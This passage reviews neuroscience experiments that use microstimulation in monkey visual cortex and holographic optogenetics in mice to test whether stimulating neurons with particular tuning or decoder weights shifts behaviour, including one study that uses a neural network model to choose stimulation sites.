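Most MT neurons are tuned to binocular disparity as well as motion. Binocular disparity is the small difference between the positions of an object's image in the two eyes, which the brain uses to judge depth. Patches of MT with strong disparity tuning alternate with patches where it is weak. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) tested whether both kinds of patch contribute to judgments of direction.

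They stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys, with 20 µA, during the usual random-dot task. They accepted a site if direction tuning stayed strong over at least 300 µm and the preferred direction varied by no more than 45 degrees. Disparity tuning played no part in the selection. Disparity was also irrelevant to the correct answer, but the experimenters set the depth of the dots to suit the cells at each site, so every site responded near its maximum. They then scored disparity tuning with an index,

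DTI = (Rmax − Rmin) / (Rmax − S)

where Rmax and Rmin are the responses to the most and least preferred disparity and S is the activity without any stimulus. A value near 0 means that depth hardly matters to the cells, and a value near 1 means that the wrong depth silences their response.

In two of the monkeys, S and T, the shift tended to be smaller at sites with a higher index. The correlation was −0.69 in monkey S and −0.52 in monkey T, so the index accounted for 48% and 27% of the variance. At a site with an index of 0.37, the current had an effect equivalent to a 38.7-point change in coherence, while at a site with an index of 0.87 it had no detectable effect. The current almost always had a significant effect at sites with an index below 0.5, and much less often at sites above it.

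DeAngelis and Newsome found no evidence that disparity-tuned sites carry poorer information about direction. In 571 separate recordings, 162 from monkey S and the rest from other animals, the strength of direction tuning did not correlate significantly with the strength of disparity tuning (r = 0.09). The preferred direction was no more variable around disparity-tuned sites, and the cells there fired just as strongly. A decoder trained on these neurons should therefore recover the direction of motion about as well as one trained on neurons at other sites, yet stimulating the disparity-tuned sites mostly did not change the monkeys' choices.

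Data from monkey T count against another explanation, that the current simply fails to excite disparity-tuned tissue. In a separate experiment, the same animal judged depth instead of direction, and the pattern reversed. Stimulation worked best at strongly disparity-tuned sites and had little or no effect at weakly tuned ones. The two experiments presumably used different sites of the same kind, so the comparison is between types of column. Even so, the depth experiment shows that the perturbation can change behavior when the task uses those neurons, which most null results do not show. The direction signal in disparity-tuned columns can therefore be called behaviorally inert only in the direction task, and only for monkeys S and T.

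Unlike the other two monkeys, monkey R showed no correlation between disparity tuning and the size of the shift across its 28 sites (r = −0.025), and stimulating strongly disparity-tuned sites often biased its choices. It was also better at the task, with an average threshold without stimulation of 16.1% coherence, against 21.5% and 22.8% for the other two. That fits the idea that it drew on a larger set of columns, though a comparison of three animals is weak evidence.

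One remaining explanation is that disparity-tuned columns do not project to the circuits that judge motion, in which case monkey R must have been wired differently from the others. DeAngelis and Newsome prefer a second, that all the columns connect to those circuits and each monkey learned its own weighting of them during training. Relying only on columns that are not tuned for depth would be an easy strategy, because those columns respond well at any dot depth and the monkey would never have to switch between sets of neurons. Nobody had traced the projections, so monkey R is the main evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

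The readout also changed with the stimulus. At one moderately disparity-tuned site, the current had the same effect as a 17-point change in coherence when the dots appeared at the preferred depth. The effect vanished in the next block, when the experimenters moved the dots to a nonpreferred depth, and returned at the same size when they moved the dots back. Across the 65 sites where this comparison was possible, the effect tended to depend more on depth where disparity tuning was stronger (r = 0.37), although the scatter was wide. The monkeys saw one depth per block, which would have made it easier for them to favor the matching columns.

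Stimulating disparity-tuned columns does affect choices when a task requires both direction and disparity signals. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* used a transparent rotating cylinder made of two sheets of dots that move in opposite directions. Which way the cylinder appears to turn depends on which sheet is in front. Adding a rightward signal at all depths, or a "near" signal for all directions, should not favor either rotation. Only a signal for a combination, such as rightward and near, can favor one. Stimulation shifted the monkeys' reports of the rotation, so the current must have supplied the combined signal and the readout must have used it.

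### Four choices in area MSTd

Neurons in the dorsal part of the medial superior temporal area (MSTd) respond to a more complicated signal of the same kind, called optic flow. This is the pattern of motion that sweeps across the eye when an animal moves, and MSTd neurons have large receptive fields that respond to it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex*, studied two components of this flow. Translation is sideways movement to the left or right, and roll is rotation around the line of sight, as when the head tilts toward one shoulder.

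Two macaques chose among four targets. They looked up or down to report the two directions of roll, and left or right to report the two directions of sideways translation, so each choice indicated both the type of flow and its direction. The "fine" version of the task added a small amount of rotation or sideways motion to the expanding pattern that an animal sees when it walks forward. The "coarse" version used pure rotation or pure sideways motion at coherences of 0 to 8%.

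More than half of the recorded sites (54.5% in one monkey and 69.7% in the other) carried both roll and translation signals. Neighboring sites within about 200 µm had similar tuning, so current from one electrode could still reach a fairly uniform group of neurons. Li and colleagues applied 20 or 40 µA on half of the trials. Stimulating one site that preferred clockwise roll and rightward translation increased clockwise choices on roll trials and rightward choices on translation trials.

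Across all sites, the effects of stimulation matched the tuning less consistently than in MT. In the fine roll task, stimulation produced a significant shift in 56 of 130 sessions (43%), and 36 of those shifts were in the direction that the tuning predicted. In the coarse task, it produced a significant shift in 60 of 114 sessions (53%), 42 of them in the predicted direction. The other 20 shifts in the fine task and 18 in the coarse task went the opposite way, compared with one of 30 in MT. The median shift was also small, at 0.75 degrees in the fine task and 0.82 points of coherence in the coarse task, where it was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the monkeys' psychometric curves. Stimulation shifted translation judgments somewhat more.

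The wrong-way shifts tended to come from sites whose preferred flow was close to the expanding reference pattern, while sites that preferred nearly pure rotation tended to shift choices as predicted. Neurons that prefer flow close to expansion respond almost equally to clockwise and counterclockwise roll, so exciting them moves the population very little along the coding direction for roll. Whatever else the current excites nearby could then determine the direction of the shift. Li and colleagues also found larger shifts at sites that separated the two roll directions better, as measured by d′.

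The four-target design also tests whether stimulation changes which type of flow the monkey reports. In the fine version, stimulating sites that preferred translation shifted choices on ambiguous trials toward the left and right targets, and stimulating sites that preferred roll shifted them toward the up and down targets (p = 0.0012, both monkeys pooled). In the coarse version, this relationship was marginal in one monkey and absent in the other.

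Stimulation also reduced the monkeys' correct answers by 4 to 10% across conditions. Li and colleagues suspect that current spreading into clusters with different tuning added noise, but they don't rule out that the monkeys noticed the current and were distracted, or that it excited passing fibers. They argue that the loss of accuracy doesn't explain the shifts in the wrong direction, since those did not occur mainly in sessions with poor performance.

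### Face-selective sites in inferotemporal cortex

Inferotemporal cortex (IT) is a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Cells there that respond more to faces than to other objects cluster in patches, which can guide an electrode even though IT has no simple map of direction or position. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, used this clustering as Salzman and colleagues had used direction columns. Their monkeys judged whether a noisy picture showed a face or something else. Current biased the judgments toward "face" at face-selective sites but not at other sites. The bias grew with the site's selectivity for faces and with the size of the face-selective cluster, and it depended on the timing of the current.

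This closely parallels the MT result, with a visual category in place of a direction. But a category judgment with two answers gives little information about what changed. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, had monkeys compare images and found that current in a face patch strongly distorted their judgments of faces when the electrode was near the center of the patch. Judgments of many other objects were unaffected. But the current did alter judgments of some objects with a face-compatible shape, such as apples, and even of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch. Recordings alone would have given no indication that the patch played a role in seeing those last objects. Neurons that are silent for an object can evidently still influence its perception when a current makes them fire, so the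 readout is broader than the natural responses suggest.

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brains of epilepsy patients to find the source of their seizures, and the patients can say what they see. Cicmil and Krug describe conflicting results from face-selective regions. In one group of patients, stimulating about two thirds of the face-selective sites either caused face-related hallucinations or briefly disrupted the naming of familiar faces. In another study, stimulating the fusiform face area, a face-selective region on the underside of the temporal lobe, either produced nothing or made patients see a simple spot of light. Electrodes on the surface of the brain excite a large and poorly known volume of tissue, which could explain part of the disagreement. Differences between the patients may also have contributed.

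### Choosing the site with a model

Outside clusters of face cells, experimenters usually can't name the preferred stimulus of an IT site in advance, so they don't know which two answers to offer the monkey. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) used an artificial neural network to choose the answers for two macaques with Utah arrays, small grids of electrodes, in IT.

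They first matched a network to each monkey's brain. They trained image-recognition networks whose units sit at fixed positions on a two-dimensional sheet, with an objective that penalizes a layer when the similarity of its units' responses doesn't track how close together they are. The penalty for a layer is 1 − Corr(r, D), where r holds the correlations between pairs of nearby units and D holds 1/(distance + 1) for the same pairs. This produces a smooth map, including clusters of units that prefer one category. Each monkey then looked at 4,000 computer-generated images while the experimenters recorded from the arrays. They tried a simulated array in many positions and orientations on the network's sheet and kept the placement where its responses best matched those of the real array. This paired every real electrode with a location on the sheet. The match was loose, with a linear mapping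 from the network predicting at most 27% of the variance in the recorded responses, and none for some combinations of network and array.

In the next step they tried out experiments inside the network. For each electrode site they used an image generator to make sequences of seven pictures that should raise the site's activity gradually from far below its average to far above it. This gives every site its own stimulus axis, which plays the part that signed coherence plays in MT. They then simulated a current at the partner site and recorded which end of the sequence the network's representation of a picture resembled more. The simulated current changed the activity of a unit at distance d from the electrode by

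Δr(d) = min(r_base + γf, r_max) · exp(−d/λ(I))

Here f is the pulse frequency, γ converts pulses into firing, r_base is a baseline of 30 spikes per second and r_max is a ceiling of 200. The length λ(I) grows with the current I. If the rate at the tip reaches the ceiling, a unit at distance λ gains about 74 spikes per second and a unit at 2λ gains about 27.

The formula boosts units within a ball, by an amount that falls with distance from the center and doesn't depend on their tuning. It doesn't suppress any units. Histed and colleagues found that real current excites a sparser and more scattered set of cells. Activity then spreads through the circuit. Mehrer and colleagues had no recordings of the monkeys' neurons during stimulation, so they couldn't check how closely the simulated pattern resembled the real one.

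Finally, they tested the combinations of site and image sequence with the largest predicted effects in the monkeys. A monkey saw one picture from a sequence for 200 milliseconds and, after a short gap, chose which of the sequence's two end pictures was more similar to the one it had seen. On a random half of the trials, one electrode delivered 50 µA for 200 milliseconds, starting 75 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They measured the effect as the change in the area under the psychometric curve.

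Across both monkeys, the predicted and observed shifts had a correlation of 0.53 (p = 0.0012). The correlations for the individual monkeys were 0.58 and 0.53, with wide confidence intervals of 0.20 to 0.89 and 0.16 to 0.85. The network ranked the combinations better than chance, but its predictions explained only 28% of the variance in the shifts. It also overestimated the size of the shifts. In this first experiment the monkeys' average shift was not significantly above zero, so the stimulation did not reliably move choices in the intended direction, even though its effects tended to follow the predicted order.

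In a second experiment, stimulation did shift the monkey's choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but predictions no longer correlated with outcomes. The experiment covered only nine sites, and only one monkey took part because the signal from the other's implant had deteriorated. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given roughly 0.09. Mehrer and colleagues attribute the lost correlation to the fading recordings, and they acknowledge that no single experiment showed both effects. They did not compare the sites and sequences the model chose with random ones, so how much the model contributed is unknown. The implants have since been removed, so that comparison will need new animals.

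Mehrer and colleagues also turned the network's perturbed activity back into pictures. Simulating current at a face-selective site changed a cat's tail into a second face and enlarged a bear's face. The researchers compare this with a patient who saw illusory faces on whatever he was looking at when current was applied over a face-selective region. The resemblance is suggestive, but the pictures show the network's representation under an assumed spread of current, and the monkeys gave no comparable report.

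### What the current changed and what the monkeys perceived

The experiments in MT, MSTd and IT show that adding activity at a site is enough to bias a choice. Newsome and colleagues tested whether an animal normally needs such activity by destroying part of MT with a toxin. The monkey's threshold for motion in the affected half of the visual field rose three- to eightfold, then recovered within a week when the lesion was small.

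None of these experiments recorded which neurons fired during stimulation. Inferring this from the tuning of cells near the electrode tip can be unreliable, as the wrong-way shifts in MSTd show. Measuring the perturbation vector itself requires recording during stimulation, as researchers have done in motor and prefrontal cortex.

It is even harder to determine whether stimulation changes what a monkey perceives. A monkey that chooses "rightward" more often may see more rightward motion, or it may see the same dots as before while the extra activity enters the decision at a later point. Its choices would be the same in both cases. The psychometric shift can be expressed as an equivalent amount of added motion, but that unit comes from the analysis and is not evidence of what the monkey saw.

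### Whether the bias is a learned strategy

The more damaging objection is that the monkeys had learned to respond to the current. They trained for a long time, received current on half of the trials in a session, and wanted the reward. An animal that could feel the stimulation might have treated it as a cue, in which case its bias would not be evidence of how it normally judges motion.

Several features of the MT experiments make it unlikely that the monkeys learned to use the current as a cue. Besides the reward rule and the changing preferred directions, the response targets moved from site to site, so the monkeys had no fixed eye movement to learn. A cue that the monkeys felt should also work wherever the dots appear, but the bias mostly vanished when the dots appeared outside the receptive field. In the survey by Cicmil and Krug, monkeys detected current outside V1 only after extensive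 training to detect it.

Experiments with other response options also suggest that stimulation acts like added visual motion. When monkeys could respond as soon as they were ready, current in MT sped up choices of the neurons' preferred direction and slowed choices of the opposite one, as extra motion would. It affected response times even on trials where the monkey chose the opposite direction. Current in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity builds up as a monkey reaches a decision, also changed choices and their timing. When monkeys could decline a difficult choice and take a safe reward instead, stimulation of motion areas altered their confidence much as a change in the dots' motion would have. If the monkeys had merely sensed something odd, they should have declined more often in all conditions.

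Stimulation also affects behavior outside two-choice tasks. When monkeys could report any direction in a continuous range, their answers still reflected the stimulated neurons, and cells with widely different preferences combined to shape the reported direction. Groh, Born and Newsome (1997), in *How Is a Sensory Map Read Out*, stimulated MT while monkeys tracked a moving target with their eyes, which involves no choice between alternatives. They used the changes in eye movement to test rules by which the motor system might extract a target's velocity from the map.

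A narrower form of the objection is harder to answer, and the disparity result supports it. If DeAngelis and Newsome are right, monkeys S and T had learned to ignore well-tuned direction columns, and monkey R had learned to use them. The effect of the current then depends on the readout that an animal acquired in training on one task. DeAngelis and Newsome also note that the bias at a single site often wanes during a session. This could mean that the monkey is learning to discount a misleading signal, though neurons that tire under repeated current would produce the same decline. They propose deliberately changing a monkey's strategy while probing the contribution of a single column. If the bias at that column changed along with the strategy, the animal must be able to alter the weighting, and fixed wiring could not account for the differences among the three monkeys.

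## Stimulating mouse neurons selected by tuning or decoder weight

In mouse V1, neurons that respond to different orientations are intermixed, so an electrode cannot favor neurons with similar tuning as it can in the columns of MT. Researchers have therefore used holographic optogenetics to test coding directions there. Most of these experiments chose cells by their tuning, but one recent experiment in another brain area chose them by their decoder weights.

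### Replacing a grating with stimulated cells

In 2019, two groups tested whether exciting chosen V1 cells could make a mouse act as if it had seen a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes. Both used a go/no-go task, in which the mouse licks a spout for water when it sees one orientation and must not lick for the perpendicular one.

Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, trained seven mice to lick for vertical gratings and ignore horizontal ones, punishing wrong licks with a puff of air. They imaged layers 2/3 of the cortex, near the surface, and the deeper layer 5. They picked cells that strongly preferred one of the two gratings, about 40 for each grating, and used random ensembles of the same size from the surrounding cells as controls.

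On three quarters of the trials, the mice saw a high-contrast grating, usually during stimulation. On the rest, they saw no grating, and the laser stimulated a tuned ensemble, a random ensemble or no neurons. The mice received water or air puffs on trials without a grating by the same rule as on visual trials, so they could learn what the stimulation meant. In the MT experiments, by contrast, the reward depended only on the dots.

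One mouse told the two tuned ensembles apart in its first session, with no grating on the screen. Its d′, which here compares its rates of correct and incorrect licking, was 2.2 over 22 trials. For the other six, the researchers paired stimulation with faint gratings and raised the contrast from 2% to 5% over several sessions. The mice discriminated these gratings better when the laser also excited the matching tuned cells. Within two sessions after this training, all six could tell the tuned ensembles apart without a grating.

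Five mice continued for many weeks. Over 112 sessions, they responded correctly on 91.1% of trials with gratings and 89.5% of trials with stimulation alone, a difference that was not significant.

Because stimulation trials carried rewards, the mice might have memorized two artificial sensations. To test this, Marshel and colleagues shifted the imaged volume by 30 µm in depth and used the same tuning criteria to choose new ensembles from cells the laser had never targeted. Three mice distinguished the new ensembles without more contrast training. A fourth mouse also succeeded, although the researchers never paired its new ensembles with a grating. The learned response therefore carried over to new cells with similar tuning. The result doesn't show that the stimulation would have driven behavior without any training.

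Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, chose cells by a different criterion. They compared which cells were active in different windows of about 200 milliseconds and defined an ensemble as a group that repeatedly fired together. In trained mice, the ensemble for the rewarded grating (the Go ensemble) had about 14 cells in layer 2/3, and the grating activated it on 88% of presentations. The researchers then used a statistical model to find "pattern completion" cells, named for the idea that activating part of a stored pattern can bring back all of it. These cells' activity best predicted that of the rest, and they had the strongest functional links to other cells.

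They scored the mice by the hit rate minus the rate of licks to the unrewarded grating. With low-contrast gratings the score was 58.3%. When the laser also excited two pattern completion cells, the score rose to 82.6% across six mice, and the number of active Go-ensemble cells on successful trials rose from 4.2 to 9.7. Exciting other cells from the Go ensemble did not recruit the rest of the ensemble in this way. About 10 of the 24 points gained came from fewer licks to the unrewarded grating, which extra activity in the Go ensemble does not obviously explain.

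The result without a grating was weaker than in Marshel and colleagues' experiment. With a gray screen, stimulating two cells recalled the Go ensemble on only about 5% of trials. The mice scored 70.8% on those trials, against 18.3% when the ensemble was only partly active. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that recalling the ensemble can trigger licking. However, this comparison is correlational, because they controlled the laser but not whether the ensemble was fully recalled. If a mouse was more alert on some trials, both full recall and licking may have been more likely.

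### What happened when the wrong cells fired

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues also stimulated 6 to 13 randomly chosen cells outside the Go ensemble while the mouse viewed the rewarded grating at normal contrast. The score fell from 81.5% to 66.8%, and the average time to lick rose from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. The laser could only excite cells, but the number of active Go-ensemble cells fell from 6.3 to 1.3, so inhibition within the circuit presumably produced the negative entries of the perturbation vector.

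Carrillo-Reid and colleagues' conclusion from this result, that such an ensemble can be necessary for the behavior, is hard to accept. During the disruption, the grating activated the Go ensemble on only 4.3% of presentations, yet the mice kept most of their score. Other neurons, perhaps in other layers or outside the imaged area, must have carried enough information for the task. The 15-point loss might also come from the extra activity itself rather than from the missing ensemble.

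In Marshel and colleagues' experiment, stimulating random ensembles initially had little effect on behavior, but some mice learned to use them. Only one of six mice could tell its two random ensembles apart right after the contrast training, and three of seven eventually could. When the researchers chose new random cells, the mice, including two that had learned the first set, performed no better than with no stimulation.

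Recordings suggest that this learning happened because repeated pairing linked the random cells to neurons tuned to the accompanying grating. Before the contrast training, exciting random cells did not preferentially activate neurons tuned to either grating. Afterward, it preferentially activated unstimulated neurons tuned to the grating paired with those cells in training.

In the trained mice, the laser activated a larger fraction of the cells in tuned ensembles than in random ones, so part of the advantage of tuned cells may reflect this stronger activation. In a separate group of four untrained mice, the two kinds of ensemble responded about equally to the laser. Those mice had no task, however, so they provide evidence only about neural activity.

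### Stimulating the cells with the largest decoder weights

The most direct test of a decoded direction comes from a preprint by Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025), *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*. They used a thin implanted lens to image and stimulate cells in the striatum, deep in the brain. Their mice pushed or pulled on a joystick that could not move. The two actions differ only slightly, tensing the same forelimb muscles in somewhat different proportions.

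The main cells of the striatum are of two types, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues found that activity in either type predicted push or pull equally well, whereas in the classical account D1 cells promote movement and D2 cells suppress it.

Their decoder was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They trained it on activity around peak force. Positive weights favored "push" and negative weights favored "pull". At the start of each stimulation session, they fitted a new decoder and formed two ensembles of equal size, one from the neurons with the most positive weights and one from those with the most negative. The ensembles had 4 to 11 cells, averaging 6.7.

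The mouse then performed its own pushes and pulls. When the force crossed 3 grams, the laser switched on within about 2 milliseconds and stayed on for 100 milliseconds. On some trials it stimulated the push ensemble, on others the pull ensemble, and on the rest neither, so each ensemble was paired with both actions.

In the recordings, the light made each targeted ensemble more active, while the opposite ensemble behaved like the other untargeted cells. The decoder's weighted sum moved toward "push" when the laser hit the push ensemble and toward "pull" when it hit the pull ensemble, so the perturbation had a component along the decoder weights with the intended sign.

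The table shows how the force of the ongoing action had changed by the end of the 100 milliseconds. The ensemble that the laser excites matches the action if it is the push ensemble during a push or the pull ensemble during a pull.

| Stimulated cells | Sessions (mice) | Matching ensemble | Opposite ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 (9) | Force increased | No significant change |
| D2 | 9 (5) | Force increased | No significant change |

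For both cell types, the matching ensemble also had a significantly larger effect than the opposite one. The force rose sooner when the laser excited D1 cells. The preprint's main text gives the direction and significance of these changes, but not their size in grams.

The opposite ensemble is a better control than a random one because it had the same number of cells and decoder weights of similar size. A general effect of the laser, such as startling the mouse or energizing any movement, should have appeared with both ensembles. A learned strategy is also less likely than in the visual experiments, because the mice trained for three weeks without stimulation and the force changed within 100 milliseconds, which leaves little time for a deliberate response.

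The D2 result contradicts a simple version of the classical account, in which D2 cells suppress movement. Earlier experiments that stimulated D2 cells in bulk had supported this idea, but bulk stimulation excites push and pull cells together, so it may hide what a small, action-specific group does.

Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues found that exciting the push ensemble strengthened pushes but did not significantly weaken pulls. If a fixed readout converted striatal activity into signed force, positive for a push and negative for a pull, the excitation would add the same amount to the force whatever the mouse was doing, so it would strengthen pushes and weaken pulls. The results fit a readout whose slope depends on the current state, so that the push ensemble amplifies a push already under way but has little effect on a pull. The experiment might also have missed a small weakening of pulls.

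The laser came on only after the mouse had started to push or pull, so the experiment did not test whether an ensemble can determine which action the mouse chooses. The researchers could decode the action before it began, but the best weights at that stage pointed in a different direction from the weights at peak force, and different cells carried them. The researchers did not stimulate those preparatory ensembles.

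The experiment also can't separate the effect of decoder weights from that of activation patterns, because the chosen cells satisfied both criteria. The push ensemble was more active during pushes, and the pull ensemble was more active during pulls.

### How activity spreads to similarly tuned cells

A few dozen stimulated cells presumably affect behavior largely through the other cells they activate. Marshel and colleagues measured this spread by training a classifier to tell vertical from horizontal gratings using only the activity of neurons that the laser had never targeted and that were not close to any target. They then applied the classifier to trials with stimulation and no grating.

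In the untrained mice, the classifier matched activity to the correct grating far more often after exciting tuned ensembles of about 30 cells than after exciting random ensembles, which did no better than no stimulation. In trained mice, exciting more tuned cells with the laser made other cells with the same preference more likely to become active and cells with the perpendicular preference less likely to.

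Exciting tuned cells in layer 2/3 activated similarly tuned cells in both layers 2/3 and 5, while exciting tuned cells in layer 5 activated similarly tuned cells in layer 5 but had no selective effect on layer 2/3. Layer 5 ensembles were also more effective than layer 2/3 ensembles of the same size, for both the classifier and the mice's behavior (p = 0.023 for behavior). Across both layers, the classifier's accuracy leveled off near 100% once the laser excited about 20 cells with the same preference, and behavior followed a similar curve.

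Marshel and colleagues found that, across mice and types of stimulation, the classifier's accuracy explained 66% of the variance in the mice's accuracy. They also checked whether the population activity simply reflected licking. The activity followed the same course in sessions where a mouse mostly licked wrongly as in sessions where it performed well, which suggests that the activity represented the grating and not the action.

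### Decoders and illusory contours

Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, applied the same logic to illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the image has none. In the best-known example, three black circles with missing wedges seem to lie behind a white triangle.

Shin and colleagues showed mice two images that each contained an illusory bar, and two more that recombined the halves of the first pair so that the bar disappeared. All four images used the same parts, so a cell that responded only to an image with a bar must have been sensitive to the arrangement. About 4.3% of the cells in layer 2/3 met this criterion for one of the two bars. The researchers call these cells IC-encoders, and call cells that respond to the individual parts segment responders.

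They trained a linear decoder to identify which of the four images a mouse was seeing, then stimulated each group of cells with no image on the screen. They decoded only from neurons more than 50 µm from every target, to exclude cells that the light might have reached directly. After the laser excited an average of 18 IC-encoders, the decoder assigned the activity to the corresponding image 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 48% for real images held out from training. Exciting about 22 segment responders did not produce recognizable activity in the surrounding V1 cells, and the decoder's median accuracy was 23%.

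A smaller experiment, in only two mice, measured the effects in other visual areas. Shin and colleagues report that the pattern reversed there, with segment responders producing recognizable activity and IC-encoders not. However, the median accuracies were nearly identical, at 27.8% for segment responders and 27.5% for IC-encoders. The segment-responder result was barely significant (p = 0.046, 22 ensembles), and the IC-encoder result was not significant (11 ensembles). This is weak evidence that the two kinds of cell affect these areas differently.

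The mice in this study gave no behavioral report of the stimulation. The decoder's recognition of an evoked pattern shows that the evoked activity resembles visual activity in the features the decoder weights, but not that the animal saw a bar or that downstream circuits use those features. A behavioral test seems feasible, because other researchers have found that mice trained to discriminate real edges generalize to illusory ones. If exciting IC-encoders in such a mouse produced the response it had learned for the corresponding real edge, that would be much stronger evidence.

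### Small and large ensembles can push in opposite directions

*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, a preprint by Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), shows that the size of a stimulated ensemble can change the direction of its effect on neighboring cells. The researchers stimulated more than 1,000 ensembles in V1 of 15 mice while the mice viewed a gray screen. Each ensemble had 1 to 100 cells that preferred the same orientation.

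A decoder trained on visual responses then estimated an orientation from the activity of cells outside the stimulated zone. The researchers measured the angle between this estimate and the stimulated cells' preferred orientation, and subtracted the 45 degrees expected by chance. A negative value means that the activity outside the zone moved toward that orientation.

Stimulating 10 to 100 cells moved the neighbors' activity toward the stimulated orientation, while stimulating only one or two moved it away. Results varied widely among ensembles, but the reversal also held when the researchers compared each ensemble with its own unstimulated trials.

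The explanation involves inhibitory neurons that contain the signaling molecule somatostatin. Excitatory cells in V1 tend to excite others with the same preferred orientation, which would strengthen that orientation in the population. But Ogando and colleagues found that excitatory cells also activate somatostatin cells with the same preference, which oppose this effect by preferentially suppressing excitatory cells with that preference.

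Stimulating about 11 similarly tuned somatostatin cells directly made the decoder less likely to output those cells' preferred orientation. Exciting ensembles of any size suppressed their excitatory neighbors on average. With large ensembles, though, the suppression fell mainly on cells that preferred the perpendicular orientation, so the stimulated orientation became relatively more strongly represented.

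This complicates using r · p to predict a behavioral effect. As an invented example, suppose two stimulated cells each add one unit to a readout and 500 neighbors each subtract 0.01 units on average. The total is −3, even though both stimulated cells favor the positive answer. If 30 such cells were stimulated instead, and the neighbors each added 0.01 units on average, the total would be +35. Ogando and colleagues did not measure behavior, so their experiment doesn't show whether stimulating a small ensemble would bias a mouse's choices the wrong way.

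Ogando and colleagues' result appears to conflict with Carrillo-Reid and colleagues' finding that stimulating two cells could reactivate a whole ensemble and improve performance, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues picked two unusually influential cells and stimulated them in trained mice, mostly while a grating was visible. Ogando and colleagues averaged over many ensembles chosen for their tuning, in mice that were not performing a task. Nobody has yet compared the two selection rules in the same animals.

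### Limits of these experiments

The experimenters stimulated ensembles of a few to a few dozen cells, choosing those with the clearest tuning or largest decoder weights. The results therefore provide little evidence about the many weakly tuned neurons that also contribute to a population's coding direction. The light only excited cells, so any decreases in activity came from the circuit's own inhibition, which, according to Ogando and colleagues, changes with ensemble size.

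Stimulation often produced stronger activity than normal. Marshel and colleagues found that stimulating tuned ensembles recruited a larger population response than real gratings did. In Carrillo-Reid and colleagues' experiment, a normal-contrast grating activated about 6.5 Go-ensemble cells, while stimulating two cells and showing a faint grating together activated 9.7 on successful trials. Laser pulses also make the chosen cells fire together in a rhythm set by the experimenter, such as the ten pulses at 10 per second that Shin and colleagues used. Stimulation of this kind can show that a pathway to behavior exists, but not that the pathway has much influence at the strength and timing of ordinary activity.

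The effect of training is hardest to separate from the effect of stimulation in Marshel and colleagues' experiment, because the reward depended on the laser and learning the visual task had already made activity spread more strongly among similarly tuned cells. As in MT, training may have helped to build the readout behind these results.

The samples were also small. The D2 result in the striatum comes from nine sessions in five mice, with each session counted once for pushes and once for pulls to give 18 data points. Marshel and colleagues report that mice could discriminate ensembles of only two layer 5 cells each, but they tested this in 47 trials with two mice, which they picked because they were the most sensitive. The result is therefore probably a poor guide to what two cells can do in a typical mouse.

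## Tests of whether a neuron's code predicts its effect on choice

In the mouse experiments on gratings and pushes, researchers chose to stimulate neurons whose activity distinguished two stimuli or two actions. Exciting them usually moved behavior in the expected direction, but their code may not have been the reason. A more demanding test is to stimulate neurons with different codes, including some with no apparent code, in the same task.

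A neuron's code predicts its effect on choice only if the readout weights neurons according to what they encode. If the readout does this, exciting neurons that don't distinguish the stimuli should not change choices.

### Neurons with and without a whisker preference

In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) ran this test in mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch signals mainly from the whiskers on the opposite (contralateral) side of the face. A device moved whiskers on both sides at once, and the mouse licked one of two spouts to report which side had moved farther. Some mice learned to lick on the side of the larger movement and others on the opposite side. A bias toward reporting the contralateral whiskers therefore meant licking different spouts in the two groups, so a habit of licking one side could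 not explain it.

Barrel cortex clearly affected these choices. Silencing it with a drug in one hemisphere impaired responses to the contralateral whiskers only. When the two sides were hard to tell apart, a weak flash of light that excited the area's excitatory cells in bulk raised reports of the contralateral side by 17 percentage points. Exciting inhibitory cells lowered them by 20 points.

To find out which neurons mattered, Gauld and colleagues imaged layer 2/3 while mice did a version of the task that required them to wait for a tone before licking. About 14% of the neurons responded more strongly to whiskers on the opposite (contralateral) side, 14% to whiskers on the same (ipsilateral) side, and 72% had no significant preference. They call the last group non-coding, but note that these neurons could encode something the task didn't vary. On ambiguous trials, the number of neurons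 that predicted the mouse's choice was no greater than expected by chance.

In each session, the researchers picked two groups of 30 neurons from those that responded to the laser, one with the highest contralateral preference and one with the highest ipsilateral preference. They stimulated one group or the other while the whiskers moved by nearly equal amounts. Across 52 sessions in 13 mice, stimulating either group did not shift the average choice. Mice reported the contralateral side on 56% of trials without stimulation, 56% with stimulation of the contralateral-preferring group, and 58% with stimulation of the ipsilateral-preferring group.

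Each session had about 46 unstimulated threshold trials and 23 for each group. Even if randomness in single choices were the only source of noise, averaging over 52 such sessions could reliably detect only fairly large shifts, of about 5 points or more. A shift as large as the one from the bulk flash would have been easy to detect.

On average, only about 19 of the 30 targeted neurons responded. The more that responded, the more the mouse favored the contralateral side (r = 0.30), whereas the group's whisker preference was nearly unrelated to this bias (r = 0.05). The relation between number and bias also held when comparing the two groups within a session (r = 0.33), so differences among mice or days cannot explain it.

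Most of the targets that responded were non-coding. In a regression with separate counts for each class, the number of non-coding targets predicted the bias (p = 0.002), but the numbers of contralateral-coding and ipsilateral-coding targets did not. Gauld and colleagues conclude that neurons that were silent during the task accounted for most of the effect of stimulation.

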